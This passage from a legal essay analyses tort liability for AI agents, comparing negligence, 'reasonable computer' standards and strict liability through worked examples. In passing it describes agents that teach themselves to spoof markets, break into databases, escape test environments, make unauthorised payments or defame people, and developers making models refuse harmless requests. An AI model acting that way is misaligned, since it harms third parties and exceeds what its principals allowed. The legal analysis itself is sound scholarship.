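Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner proposed a similar rule for securities law in 2023. Under their bill, a firm would be liable for its AI system's violations without proof of intent, unless it had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. If commodity markets had such a rule, the bank whose trading agent taught itself to spoof would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent spoofing, and could not escape liability because nobody had read the reports.

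Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes considers what a defendant actually thought. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man who sent threatening messages had some awareness of how they would be taken. The Court feared that without this requirement, people would hold back lawful speech too. Software has no liberty to protect and can't be scared out of speaking, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

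That is true of the software but not of the firm. A developer worried about lawsuits may make its model refuse harmless requests, which leaves its users worse off. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse a malicious speaker just because listeners wanted to hear the lie. That doesn't quite answer the worry about developers who are merely careless. A better answer is that reasonable care doesn't require an error-free model.

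The argument's worked examples are defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money. Extending it to prison sentences would conflict with the reasoning of *Morissette*, because an engineer could then go to prison without having chosen to do wrong.

### Principals who act through risky agents

In agency law, the principal is the person or firm an agent acts for. An employer, for example, is the principal of its delivery driver and must pay if the driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the job, even if it chose and trained the driver well. It is also liable for its own carelessness if it hires someone unfit or fails to supervise them. Ayres and Balkin compare AI programs to such agents and add the case of a firm that hosts a program for others to use and should know that it may cause harm.

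They conclude that a firm should not owe less care just because it has replaced a human with software. A financial adviser who owes clients the highest standard of care would still owe it when a program picks the investments. Contract law already works this way in some places. A Connecticut statute, for example, lets two electronic agents form a binding contract even if no person knew the terms.

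But the analogy supports a stricter rule than reasonable care. The careless driver's employer pays even though the employer did nothing wrong. If a firm's agent is like an employee, a careful bookkeeping firm should pay whenever its agent works as badly as a careless bookkeeper would. Ayres and Balkin mostly avoid this result by treating a standard for the agent as a requirement that the people behind it reduce risk to a reasonable level, which is a separate theory from judging the agent's own conduct.

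Ayres and Balkin's defamation example is closer to ordinary negligence. Someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes, and it invents some. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the developer chose training material carefully, tested the model, filtered harmful output and fixed problems as they appeared. They would not ask whether the model behaved like a careless journalist, because it doesn't research a story. A warning that the model makes mistakes would not excuse careless design, and a user who published the list without checking it could be liable too.

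### The Learned Hand test

American judges often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if

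B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the right-hand side should count only the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

The figures in this example are illustrative. A firm's agent pays suppliers on behalf of clients. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that it will send $4 million to the wrong account, so the expected loss is 0.005 × $4,000,000, or $20,000 a year. The firm is considering two approval gates, where a person must confirm a payment before the agent can continue. The first would remove 90% of the risk, and the second would halve what remained.

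| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Saving | Negligent to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approval gate | $6,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 | Yes |
| Second approval gate | $5,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | No |

The court should consider each gate separately, because nearly all of the saving comes from the first gate. Otherwise a claimant could present the pair as a bargain, since together they cost $11,000 and save $19,000.

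Nobody can know the probability this precisely for an agent that has been running for a few months, but the estimate would have to be far off to change the conclusion about either gate. The first gate is worth its cost as long as the yearly chance of the loss is above about 0.17%, a third of the estimate, so a firm that left it out can't gain much by disputing the estimate. The second is worth its cost only if the chance is above 2.5%, five times the estimate.

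The burden of a precaution includes any usefulness the agent loses because of it. Herbosch observes that checking every output by hand could in theory prevent all the damage, but would remove much of the reason for having an agent. Too many checks can also do harm by causing "alert fatigue", in which people who keep having to dismiss harmless warnings stop reading them. The second gate could raise the risk if it made staff careless at the first.

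Jurors seldom see the formula, and the lawyers usually argue about cost and danger in ordinary language.

### Industry custom and expert skill

Hand also wrote the leading opinion on industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two barges sank in a storm off New Jersey while under tow. The tugs had missed the weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers, which few tug owners supplied. The court still held the tugs' owners liable, because receivers were cheap and reliable, and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

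Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care but isn't conclusive. But according to Choi, a reasonable developer doesn't have to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. Most disputes will probably concern precautions that are available and known to work but that many firms haven't adopted.

Agents are so new that few customs exist, so a court will have to look for substitutes, perhaps in the documents that firms have published. Ramakrishnan notes that California and New York now require large developers to have written safety protocols. These must address risks that include models committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. Several developers have also made voluntary safety commitments to governments. A claimant could use such documents to show that a firm knew of a danger and thought it could do something about it.

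One firm's caution is also useful evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model because of its hacking ability. That decision doesn't make delay an industry custom, but it weakens the argument that delay is impossible. Expectations can change within months, as they did for test environments after the break-ins of summer 2026, so a court should judge a firm by what people in the field knew when it acted.

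The law expects more from people with special skill. Choi suggests holding someone who builds AI models to the standard of a person with the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, while someone who cleans data might only have to match a high school or college graduate. Unpaid hobbyists who build models would have to meet the same standard as paid model builders. Herbosch agrees that developers, as professionals, generally face a high standard, but says courts have been reluctant to apply it to programmers.

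Professional status can also protect a defendant. Doctors and lawyers are usually not liable if they follow an established practice of their profession, even that of a recognised minority school. Choi thinks this "customary care" standard may suit AI developers, whose methods are still changing quickly. Experts would have to testify about what the industry does, and courts could still penalise obviously unacceptable practices.

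Under customary care, the handful of companies that build the most capable models would largely set their own standard, which the court refused to allow in *The T.J. Hooper*. Customary care is also of little use for most deployers, because running a payments agent in an office is not a profession.

### When relying on an agent is careless

Most firms that use agents never train a model. They decide how far to rely on one, and Herbosch gives the most detailed account of when relying on one is negligent. Using an agent doesn't in itself raise the standard of care. The deployer must choose an agent suited to the job and then supervise it. Supervision can mean reading every output, reading only the unusual ones, or watching overall performance.

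The person in charge also needs a way to judge whether the agent is right. A doctor can compare an agent's reading of a scan with her own, but a client who uses an agent in place of a lawyer can judge the advice only by the agent's explanation, so a clear explanation matters more. Herbosch considers it more careful, other things being equal, to choose an agent that can explain its output, but he does not make this an absolute requirement.

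When nobody can check individual outputs, perhaps because the agent works too fast, Herbosch looks at the decision to use the agent and at each later decision to keep it. The bookkeeping firm therefore can't defend itself just by saying that no human could have stopped the deletions in time, because the client can ask why the firm gave the agent that job and those permissions.

Relying on an agent can also be the careful choice. A doctor who reads a scan herself and uses an agent as a second check takes more care than one who works alone. Where agents are reliably better than people, Herbosch thinks it could even be negligent not to use one.

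Herbosch thinks the care a deployer owes should depend on how much it knows. For a simple tool with well-documented limits, he would judge an informed deployer so strictly that the rule comes close to strict liability. For a complex agent whose risks no deployer could fully understand, he would ask less of the deployer and more of the developer. Developers would then have a reason to be frank about their products' faults, because a clear warning shifts responsibility to the deployer. A deployer shouldn't gain much by leaving the warnings unread, because a reasonable firm would have read them.

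Herbosch was writing about agents built for specific tasks. It is harder to say whether an agent suits the job when its maker sells it for almost any office work. A deployer can still test the agent on the particular task before giving it access to live records, so the uncertainty is a reason to test more.

A client can show that its bookkeeping firm was careless to rely on the agent and still lose on causation, because the firm can reply that human bookkeepers delete invoices too. The same problem arises in medicine, where nobody can be sure that a patient would have recovered with better treatment, and some courts award damages for the lost chance of recovery. Herbosch suggests extending this approach to AI, but courts have so far applied it mainly to medical malpractice, so the client probably couldn't rely on it.

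### Strangers and purely financial loss

A firm can be careless and still owe the victim nothing if it had no duty of care towards them. Herbosch explains that this duty comes from a relationship, such as between doctor and patient, or from a risk of physical harm, and that deploying an AI agent doesn't create a general duty. Choi expects some courts to find that developers owe no duty to distant victims whom nobody could have foreseen when the system came out.

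The law also usually imposes no duty to stop someone else from committing a crime. OpenAI is making a similar argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument would be weaker if an AI agent did the damage itself, because there would be no human criminal between the company and the harm.

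Purely financial loss is the bigger obstacle. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable to the lender for negligence, because the lender had no special relationship with them. Judges worry that a single mistake could otherwise make a firm liable to an unlimited number of strangers.

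Suppose the payments agent sends the $4 million to the wrong account, and the firm had left out the first approval gate. The client can sue under its contract with the firm. If the supplier waiting for the money goes bankrupt, it probably has no negligence claim, even though the firm failed the Hand test.

Customers are better placed than strangers to recover purely financial losses. An Air Canada customer did so when a tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation through its chatbot.

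Ramakrishnan calls the cases where victims have no claim a "remedial black hole". He imagines a sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. Ordinary doctrine would give the consumer no claim, because it would treat the developer like the accountants in *Ultramares*, or like a stock trader whose escaped parrot hands out bad investment tips. In another of his examples, a model keeps entering a company's database without damaging anything, and the company spends heavily to investigate the intrusions and protect itself. A person who did this might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but ordinary tort law offers the company no remedy when a model does it.

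The database example is similar to the break-ins of summer 2026. If a victim's losses are mainly staff time and security work, a victim who can't recover them under the intent rule may not be able to recover them under negligence law either.

Ramakrishnan proposes to deal with this by giving developers a new duty to take reasonable care not to release agents whose acts would be crimes or intentional torts if a human committed them. The claimant would still have to prove carelessness. In support, he cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a fraud victim to sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is even closer to the wrongdoing because it made the agent.

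The case for the new duty is strong when a developer has already seen its model deceive people or break into systems during testing. It is weaker for a model that has shown no such behavior, because the decision against the bank depended on warning signs about one employee.

### Technical choices before a jury

Jurors may have to decide whether a developer tested its model enough or chose a sensible training method, and experts often disagree on these questions. Herbosch gives the example of a system that detects tumours in scans. A version that misses fewer tumours may raise more false alarms, and no single score can determine which version is better. Choi adds that decades of attempts to define reasonable software development have not produced agreement.

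Claimants may also struggle to find an expert who will testify for them. According to Ramakrishnan, many independent testers used to work at the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, and need the companies' cooperation to do their work. Academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

Choi's customary care standard is one answer, since jurors can decide what developers usually do more easily than what they ought to do. Ramakrishnan prefers a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. Under it, a claimant who proved that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, could put the case to a jury without expert evidence of carelessness. The doctrine extends *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets jurors infer negligence from an accident that doesn't normally happen without it. The jury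 could still find for the firm. A stronger version would require the firm to prove that it had taken care.

The doctrine suits shocking failures better than ordinary mistakes. If the bookkeeping agent deleted every file in the client's folder, a juror could see that something had gone badly wrong, but if it confused two nearly identical invoices, the claimant would need someone to explain whether a reasonable firm would have prevented the error.

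Jurors may also be too hard on firms. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns that they may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. A firm that had added every worthwhile approval gate could then lose because the accident happened, and the negligence rule would work like strict liability.

### Early court decisions

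Most court decisions so far concern chatbots. In 2023 the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. One reason was that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, while OpenAI had evidence that it had worked to reduce errors and had warned users. The judge also thought that holding a company liable merely for releasing a model that makes mistakes would amount to strict liability.

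*Garcia v. Character Technologies* had a different result, though at an earlier stage of litigation. A mother sued after her teenage son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, which meant only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. News of a settlement came in January 2026, and no jury heard the evidence. Ramakrishnan takes the ruling as some initial evidence that claimants with shocking facts will be able to find enough proof of negligence to reach a jury.

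Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced on 16 October that it had filed three new suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These cases are a limited guide to disputes about agents, because a death clearly counts as an injury in negligence law and so the families do not face the rule on purely financial loss.

### Losses that reasonable care does not prevent

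With the first approval gate in place, the payments agent still has a 0.05% chance each year of losing the $4 million. If that happens, the firm has not been negligent, and the victim bears the whole loss unless a contract says otherwise. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

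Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability partly because useful models benefit many people who never pay for them. A developer that had to pay for every accident might keep a valuable model off the market. Negligence also covers harm that product liability may miss, such as damage by a model that escapes from an internal test before it goes on sale. These arguments mainly concern developers, and they are weaker for a firm that uses a payments agent to save on wages, because that firm keeps most of the benefit.

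Negligence law also gives weak incentives to a firm that couldn't pay for the damage. If the payments firm has only $500,000 in assets, it can't lose more than that. Leaving out the first gate then costs it an expected 0.5% of $500,000, or $2,500 a year. The gate would cost $6,000, so the firm saves money by omitting it even though the law requires it. Strict liability has the same weakness, and compulsory insurance would help only if insurers charged less to firms with gates.

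Fear of liability may also discourage developers from looking for problems, since a claimant could use a report of a dangerous test result against them. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for AI because the public depends on developers to discover the risks. He suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone and fails to take reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident. He also wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

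## The case for judging whether the agent behaved reasonably

If the bookkeeping firm took every worthwhile precaution, its client can't recover in negligence for the lost invoices, even if a human bookkeeper who deleted the same files would plainly have been careless. Under a third approach, the court compares the agent's act with what a reasonable person, or a reasonable machine, would have done with the same task, and holds the firm liable if the act falls short.

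Besides making the careful firm liable, this test can clear a careless firm that would be liable under ordinary negligence. Suppose the firm ran no trial and left the permissions at their default setting, and the agent deleted a file that the client had wrongly labelled as a copy. A competent bookkeeper would have deleted it too, so the firm owes nothing.

Judging the agent's behavior appeals to the client mostly for practical reasons. The client can prove what the agent deleted without seeing the firm's test records, and doesn't need an expert to say how much testing is enough.

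### Ryan Abbott's "reasonable computer"

The idea goes back to Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), which uses self-driving cars as its main example. Abbott thought liability for accidents caused by machines was too strict. A human driver who hits someone is liable only if negligent, while the supplier of a self-driving car was, in his view, probably strictly liable for the same accident. That makes automation more expensive, and it leads to more deaths if the machine is the safer driver.

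Abbott proposes that a supplier who proves that its machine is safer on average than a reasonable person should be liable only in negligence. The court would then examine the machine's act, not its design. He argues that accident victims have a right to careful conduct no matter how well the machine was designed, and that what the computer was "thinking" makes no difference to them.

The rule covers only tasks that a person could reasonably do, so it would apply to a robot taxi's driving software but not to its engine. It also depends on actual safety data. Abbott rejected the idea of protecting manufacturers who believed in good faith that their machines were safe. Under that approach, a carmaker that predicted one death every 200 million miles could keep its protection while its cars killed someone every 50 million miles, unless the victims proved that the company should have known better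 or had failed to monitor the cars.

Abbott meant this as a concession to suppliers, but it would be stricter than current law for many deployers. A business that uses a payments agent is usually liable only for its own negligence. If courts applied Abbott's test to deployers, the business would also be liable for careless acts by an agent it had chosen and supervised well.

Abbott would also judge humans against machines once the machines are safer than humans and practical to use. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour. If a self-driving version of the car would stop in about 100 feet, a human driver who hits the child is liable under his rule, even if no human could have stopped in time. Abbott finds a precedent in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), where an English court refused to lower the standard of care for a man of below-average intelligence.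 He makes exceptions where the better machine did not exist, was unavailable or cost too much, or where there was an overriding reason to use a person.

At that point machines would also have to match other machines. English law may not follow him on human defendants. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that under English tort law, better statistics alone do not create a duty to use an AI device and follow its advice.

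### Whom to compare the agent with

Abbott left open whether a court should compare a machine with the customary, the average or the safest technology. In *Reasonable AI*, a *Vanderbilt Law Review* article, Diamantis (2025) treats this choice as the central problem. A human benchmark is too low, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. A benchmark of other algorithms is often impossible to construct, because too few do the same job to give a meaningful average.

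Diamantis settles on a mixed standard, under which an algorithm would be negligent if it caused injury more often than the combined rate for all humans and AI doing the same kind of activity. For self-driving cars, that rate could be accidents per mile driven by all cars on the road. He gives three reasons. The combined rate exists even when there are hardly any comparable algorithms. The standard gives firms an incentive to release every algorithm that makes the activity safer overall, and no others. It also becomes stricter as algorithms improve and take over more of the work.

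In an interview for Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis agreed that a firm whose cars beat the baseline would owe nothing even if one of them malfunctioned and killed someone. For him, the comparison with the baseline decides the case. Abbott, by contrast, uses the average only to decide whether a machine qualifies for negligence treatment, and then looks at the individual act.

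### A refund agent under each benchmark

Suppose a retailer's AI agent gets 10 in every 10,000 refund decisions wrong, human staff get 50 wrong, and the only other agent on the market gets 5 wrong.

The combined rate also depends on who handles how much of the work. At first, staff across the industry decide 80% of refund requests and each agent decides 10%. A few years later, staff decide 5%, the retailer's agent 15% and the rival 80%. The combined rates are

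0.80 × 5 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 4.15

0.05 × 5 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.80

| Benchmark | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Verdict on the retailer's agent (1 per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 5 | Reasonable |
| Average of the two agents | 0.75 | Negligent |
| Best rival | 0.5 | Negligent |
| Combined rate, early | 4.15 | Reasonable |
| Combined rate, later | 0.80 | Negligent |

Between the last two rows, the agent did not get any worse. The verdict changed because the rival took over most of the work.

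The staff benchmark is lenient, since the agent could make almost five times as many mistakes as it does now and still pass. The early combined rate is nearly as lenient. If the benchmark is the best agent, every other product on the market fails, however good it is. The average of the agents works badly when there are only two, because the worse one always fails. If there were only one agent, it would always pass.

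Under Abbott's test, as long as people remain the benchmark, the court would look at the particular refund. If the agent rejected a valid receipt because it misread the date, and a competent clerk would have read it correctly, the retailer is liable, even though its agent makes a fifth as many mistakes as the staff. Courts treat people the same way, holding a driver liable for one careless turn even after thirty years of safe driving.

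But machines don't make the same mistakes as people. The refund agent may avoid hundreds of errors that tired clerks make and commit a few that no clerk would. If a court compares each act with a clerk's, the retailer pays for nearly all of the agent's odd mistakes and gets no credit for the errors the agent avoided. *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) defends a "reasonable algorithm" standard meant to allow for such differences.

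A simple error rate ignores how much each mistake costs, so refusing someone $20 and paying a fraudster $20,000 count as one mistake each. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) makes the related point that the type of mistake matters as well as the number. A court could weight errors by the loss they cause, but it would need much better data.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

A court could avoid choosing a benchmark by examining how the agent is built. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" that works this way. The standard draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that people act together only if their plans fit together and they respond to one another. Yao doesn't think software can share a plan in this sense, but users often behave as though it did.

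One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had approved the goal but had never seen the means. The standard has four architectural commitments that are meant to prevent this:

- Before any high-risk action, the agent must describe what it plans to do and get a person's confirmation. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, financially material or legally consequential, or if it affects third parties.
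- When someone may rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the interface must show its sources and how uncertain the answer is.
- During long tasks, the system must check from time to time that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, for example by renewing its permissions or limiting its tool calls.
- The developer or deployer that controls the records must keep tamper-evident logs of prompts, tool calls and approvals.

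A user who knowingly switches the agent to autonomous mode may bear more of the blame for what follows, but that choice does not authorize everything the agent does. In Yao's example, permission to send replies autonomously does not include permission to publish invented accusations about someone.

Yao argues that judges and juries mostly lack the expertise to assess an AI system's outputs, but can find out whether a product has features such as approval requirements. Some coding agents already require approval for technical steps such as running commands. Yao complains that nobody has made sure that agents also require approval at legally important points, such as a large payment.

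Despite its name, the standard measures the developer's design choices more than the agent's conduct, so it is closer to ordinary negligence than to Abbott's proposal. The refund agent could have all four features and still reject valid receipts. The list of high-risk actions is also too broad if a court reads it literally, because every refund decision affects a customer and a person would have to confirm each one. Yao admits that the standard still needs empirical testing and that users may get into the habit of confirming without reading.

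### Agents that owe legal duties

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties directly on future AI agents that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert. These duties would be about as broad as those of humans, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law, and developers would have to build the agents to refuse illegal orders.

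Earlier scholars often imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is unnecessary, because AI models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. Future agents could look up the relevant statutes and cases and consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear.

The main worry is "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for whoever controls them. The danger is greatest in government, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of damages deters them less. The proposal would therefore add to the liability of the people behind an agent, not replace it.

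An agent can't pay damages, so a legal duty on it matters mainly as a requirement for how developers build it. Such a duty has a clear advantage over a "reasonableness" test because many criminal prohibitions can be applied without comparing the agent with others. If an agent breaks into a company's database to steal information, it has done something forbidden, whatever other agents would have done. The proposal helps much less with the refund agent, whose mistakes are not crimes, because a duty to take reasonable care would again require deciding what to compare the agent with.

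### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan co-wrote the law-following proposal but opposes making developers liable for their models' "artificial negligence". The two positions are compatible because he thinks intent is easier to attribute to an agent than negligence. An agent that hires a hitman can readily be treated as having committed an intentional tort, in his view, because it can pursue ends that serve its goals. A model sometimes seems to weigh a risk badly, but a diagnostic model may produce its answer without any recognisable deliberation. In such cases, he says, asking whether the model was negligent is impractical at best and incoherent at worst.

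Abbott persuasively replies that negligence law judges outward conduct. The court in *Vaughan* did not make liability depend on the defendant's intelligence. A court need not know how the agent reached its decision to find that a receipt was valid and that a competent clerk would have accepted it.

Ramakrishnan also argues that the court should judge the developer, and his example is harder to answer. A user asks a model whether a mushroom is edible, is told that it is, eats it and falls ill. If the model made the answer up, it looks negligent. If it took the answer from an unreliable database that its developer had connected to it, it may have behaved reasonably, even though the developer was careless and the user is just as ill.

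Judging the model's behavior could also skew developers' choice of safety measures. A developer can reduce dangerous uses of its model by training it to refuse suspicious requests or by checking users' identities. Only the training makes the model look more careful, so the developer has some reason to prefer training even where identity checks would prevent more harm.

A defender of this approach could treat the database and the identity checks as parts of the agent and judge the whole system. Ramakrishnan considers a similar idea for a developer that offers several chatbots on one website, and finds it strained. The idea seems natural enough for a single product with its own database, but it moves the court's attention back towards what the firm built.

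The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, the Taskforce says in its draft that a court will need to examine both the AI and whether the defendant took reasonable steps.

### The missing baseline

Ramakrishnan's most damaging objection is that there may be no sound benchmark. If nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, their error rate is roughly the model's own, so the model can never perform worse than that benchmark.

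Diamantis's combined rate only partly avoids this. Suppose the retailer's agent came to decide 99% of refunds and staff decided the rest. If the agent's errors rose to 4 per 1,000 while the staff's stayed at 5, the combined rate would be 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 5, or 4.01, and the agent would still pass because its own rate is slightly lower. The benchmark is weakest where one product dominates, which is also where that product's mistakes affect the most people.

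General-purpose agents are also difficult to judge because no group of humans does a comparable job. Ramakrishnan imagines a household assistant that malfunctions and burns the house down, and a coding agent that builds a video site and fills it with illicit pornography. A court could compare the agent with other agents, but he sees no principled way to set up the comparison. The court would have to decide whether to include only agents with the same architecture, the same computing power or the same kind of work, and whether to compare the bare models or the models together with the software that other firms have built around them.

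Defenders can answer that courts should compare performance on the same task. Even if a model also writes poems and plans holidays, a court can compare its refund decisions with those of people and other agents. This works for payments, invoices and driving, where the same kind of decision comes up thousands of times and someone can later tell whether it was right. The agent built the video site only once, so a court couldn't make this comparison and would have to judge the firm or apply a rule that no agent may break.

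### When the benchmark moves

Even a good baseline may soon become outdated. Ramakrishnan cites Stanford's *AI Index 2026*, which reports that AI performance on an important coding test rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year. If refund agents improved that fast, the best one the retailer could buy today could be below average before its contract came up for renewal.

Diamantis counts a rising standard as an advantage because it gives firms a reason to keep up. The retailer can measure its own agent's mistakes, but it may not know that it has fallen behind, because the combined rate also depends on its competitors' mistakes and market shares, which they have little reason to publish. Diamantis notes that US states already collect much of the data his standard would need, and his main example is traffic accidents. Refund errors are unlikely to have a similar public record.

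Abbott's exceptions for human defendants suggest a way to soften the rule. He would not hold a machine to a higher standard than a person, so a better machine should count against the retailer only if it was available and affordable at the time. The court would then have to decide when a reasonable retailer would have switched, so it would again be judging the firm's own care, using the cost-benefit reasoning of the Learned Hand test. At 100,000 decisions a year, the rival agent would make 50 fewer mistakes. If each mistake costs a customer $60, switching would save customers $3,000 a year, so a retailer that declined to spend $50,000 a year on the switch would not look careless.

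## The case for liability even when reasonable care was taken

The retailer that kept its old refund agent would still make 100 wrong decisions a year, costing its customers $6,000 at $60 each. Because the retailer was not careless, it would owe them nothing under negligence law. Under strict liability, it would have to pay. Senator Hawley stated the principle at the Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The retailer could then buy the better agent or keep the old one and compensate people, and no court would need to decide which choice was reasonable.

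At the same hearing, Paul Ohm recommended that Congress make AI developers strictly liable. Roll Call quotes him praising the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, as "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. But he warned that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws. His recommendation covers only developers, so it would not make the bookkeeping firm pay for the lost invoices.

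### Precautions and risks that negligence law misses

A claimant in negligence has to name a precaution the firm should have taken. This is easy if the firm left out an approval gate, but much harder if the best precaution was a different training method that perhaps only the developer's engineers knew about. Suppose the payments agent has a remaining expected loss of $2,000 a year after the first gate, and its maker could halve that loss by spending $800 a year on better training. If no claimant could ever prove this, negligence law gives the maker no reason to spend the money. A strictly liable maker would spend the $800 to save itself $1,000, and the court would not have to know anything about training.

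Negligence law also has little effect on how much a firm uses an agent. Steven Shavell explained why in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A firm that takes due care pays for none of the accidents that still happen, so it ignores them when deciding how much of the activity to carry on. Suppose the payments firm can run its agent for three clients and has installed the first gate for each. An expected loss of $2,000 a year per client remains, and it falls on other people.

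| Client | Firm's yearly profit, after paying for the gate | Expected loss to others | Net gain to everyone | Accepted under negligence? | Accepted under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B | $4,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| C | $1,500 | $2,000 | −$500 | Yes | No |

Client C is worth accepting only because someone else bears the risk. A court could in theory find it negligent to accept client C, and Herbosch would examine the decision to use an agent at all. However, judges seldom have the figures to determine that a firm could reasonably accept two clients but not a third.

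George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that, in fairness, people should pay for harm when they expose others to much greater risks than they face in return. Drivers endanger each other about equally, so negligence is a suitable standard for accidents between them. Hugging Face was not exposing OpenAI to a comparable risk, because it was not running agents that might break into OpenAI.

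### Gabriel Weil and abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting rock. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law that judges often follow, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. A victim has to prove only that the activity caused the harm and that the harm was of the kind that makes the activity dangerous.

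In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that courts should hold developers liable for harm caused by training and deploying the most advanced AI systems, even when the developers took reasonable care. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that these systems will do what their makers want, so a developer that follows every known precaution still exposes strangers to serious danger. In a negligence case, a court would focus on whether the developer omitted a particular precaution and would rarely consider whether it should have built the system at all.

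Strict liability alone does not deal with a disaster so large that the developer could not pay for it. Weil would make developers pay in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident could have been much worse. Suppose, for illustration, that each release of a model carries a 1-in-10 chance of an accident costing $100 million and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the developer can pay at most $50 billion, the remaining $950 billion has an expected cost of $9.5 million per release. Since one release in ten leads to a smaller accident, a court would add $95 million to the damages for each smaller accident.

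American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil accepts that this rule would have to change. The bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure the chance put at 1 in 100,000. If it is really 1 in 10,000, the court should add $950 million.

A court might also reject the first step. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. The Seventh Circuit refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because ordinary care of the car would have prevented the leak. The Hugging Face attack is similar if a properly sealed test environment would have stopped it, but closer to blasting if agents that capable will sometimes escape any environment a careful firm would build.

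"Common usage" is a further obstacle. The *Restatement*'s comments treat electricity supply as common even where a single company runs the wires, because most buildings are connected to them. A court might likewise treat the most advanced models as common even though few companies train them. The rule also covers only physical harm, so a court that applied it when a model shut down a hospital would probably not extend it to a misdirected payment of $4 million.

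The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, has drafted a model state bill that avoids some of these disputes. It classes frontier AI development as ultra-hazardous, but only when an AI model causes catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not argue that the model "acted on its own". Deployers, start-ups and university researchers would not be liable. By Weil's reasoning, limiting the bill to catastrophes is a weakness, because a developer is least likely to be able to pay for catastrophic harm.

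### Defective products

US law holds a product's maker liable for manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. Only the rule on manufacturing defects is plainly strict. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory cracked and injures someone, the bottler is liable even if its inspections were excellent. Software rarely has defects of this kind because every copy is the same. For a design defect, many states require the victim to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which raises many of the same questions as proving that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Other states let the victim prove instead that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

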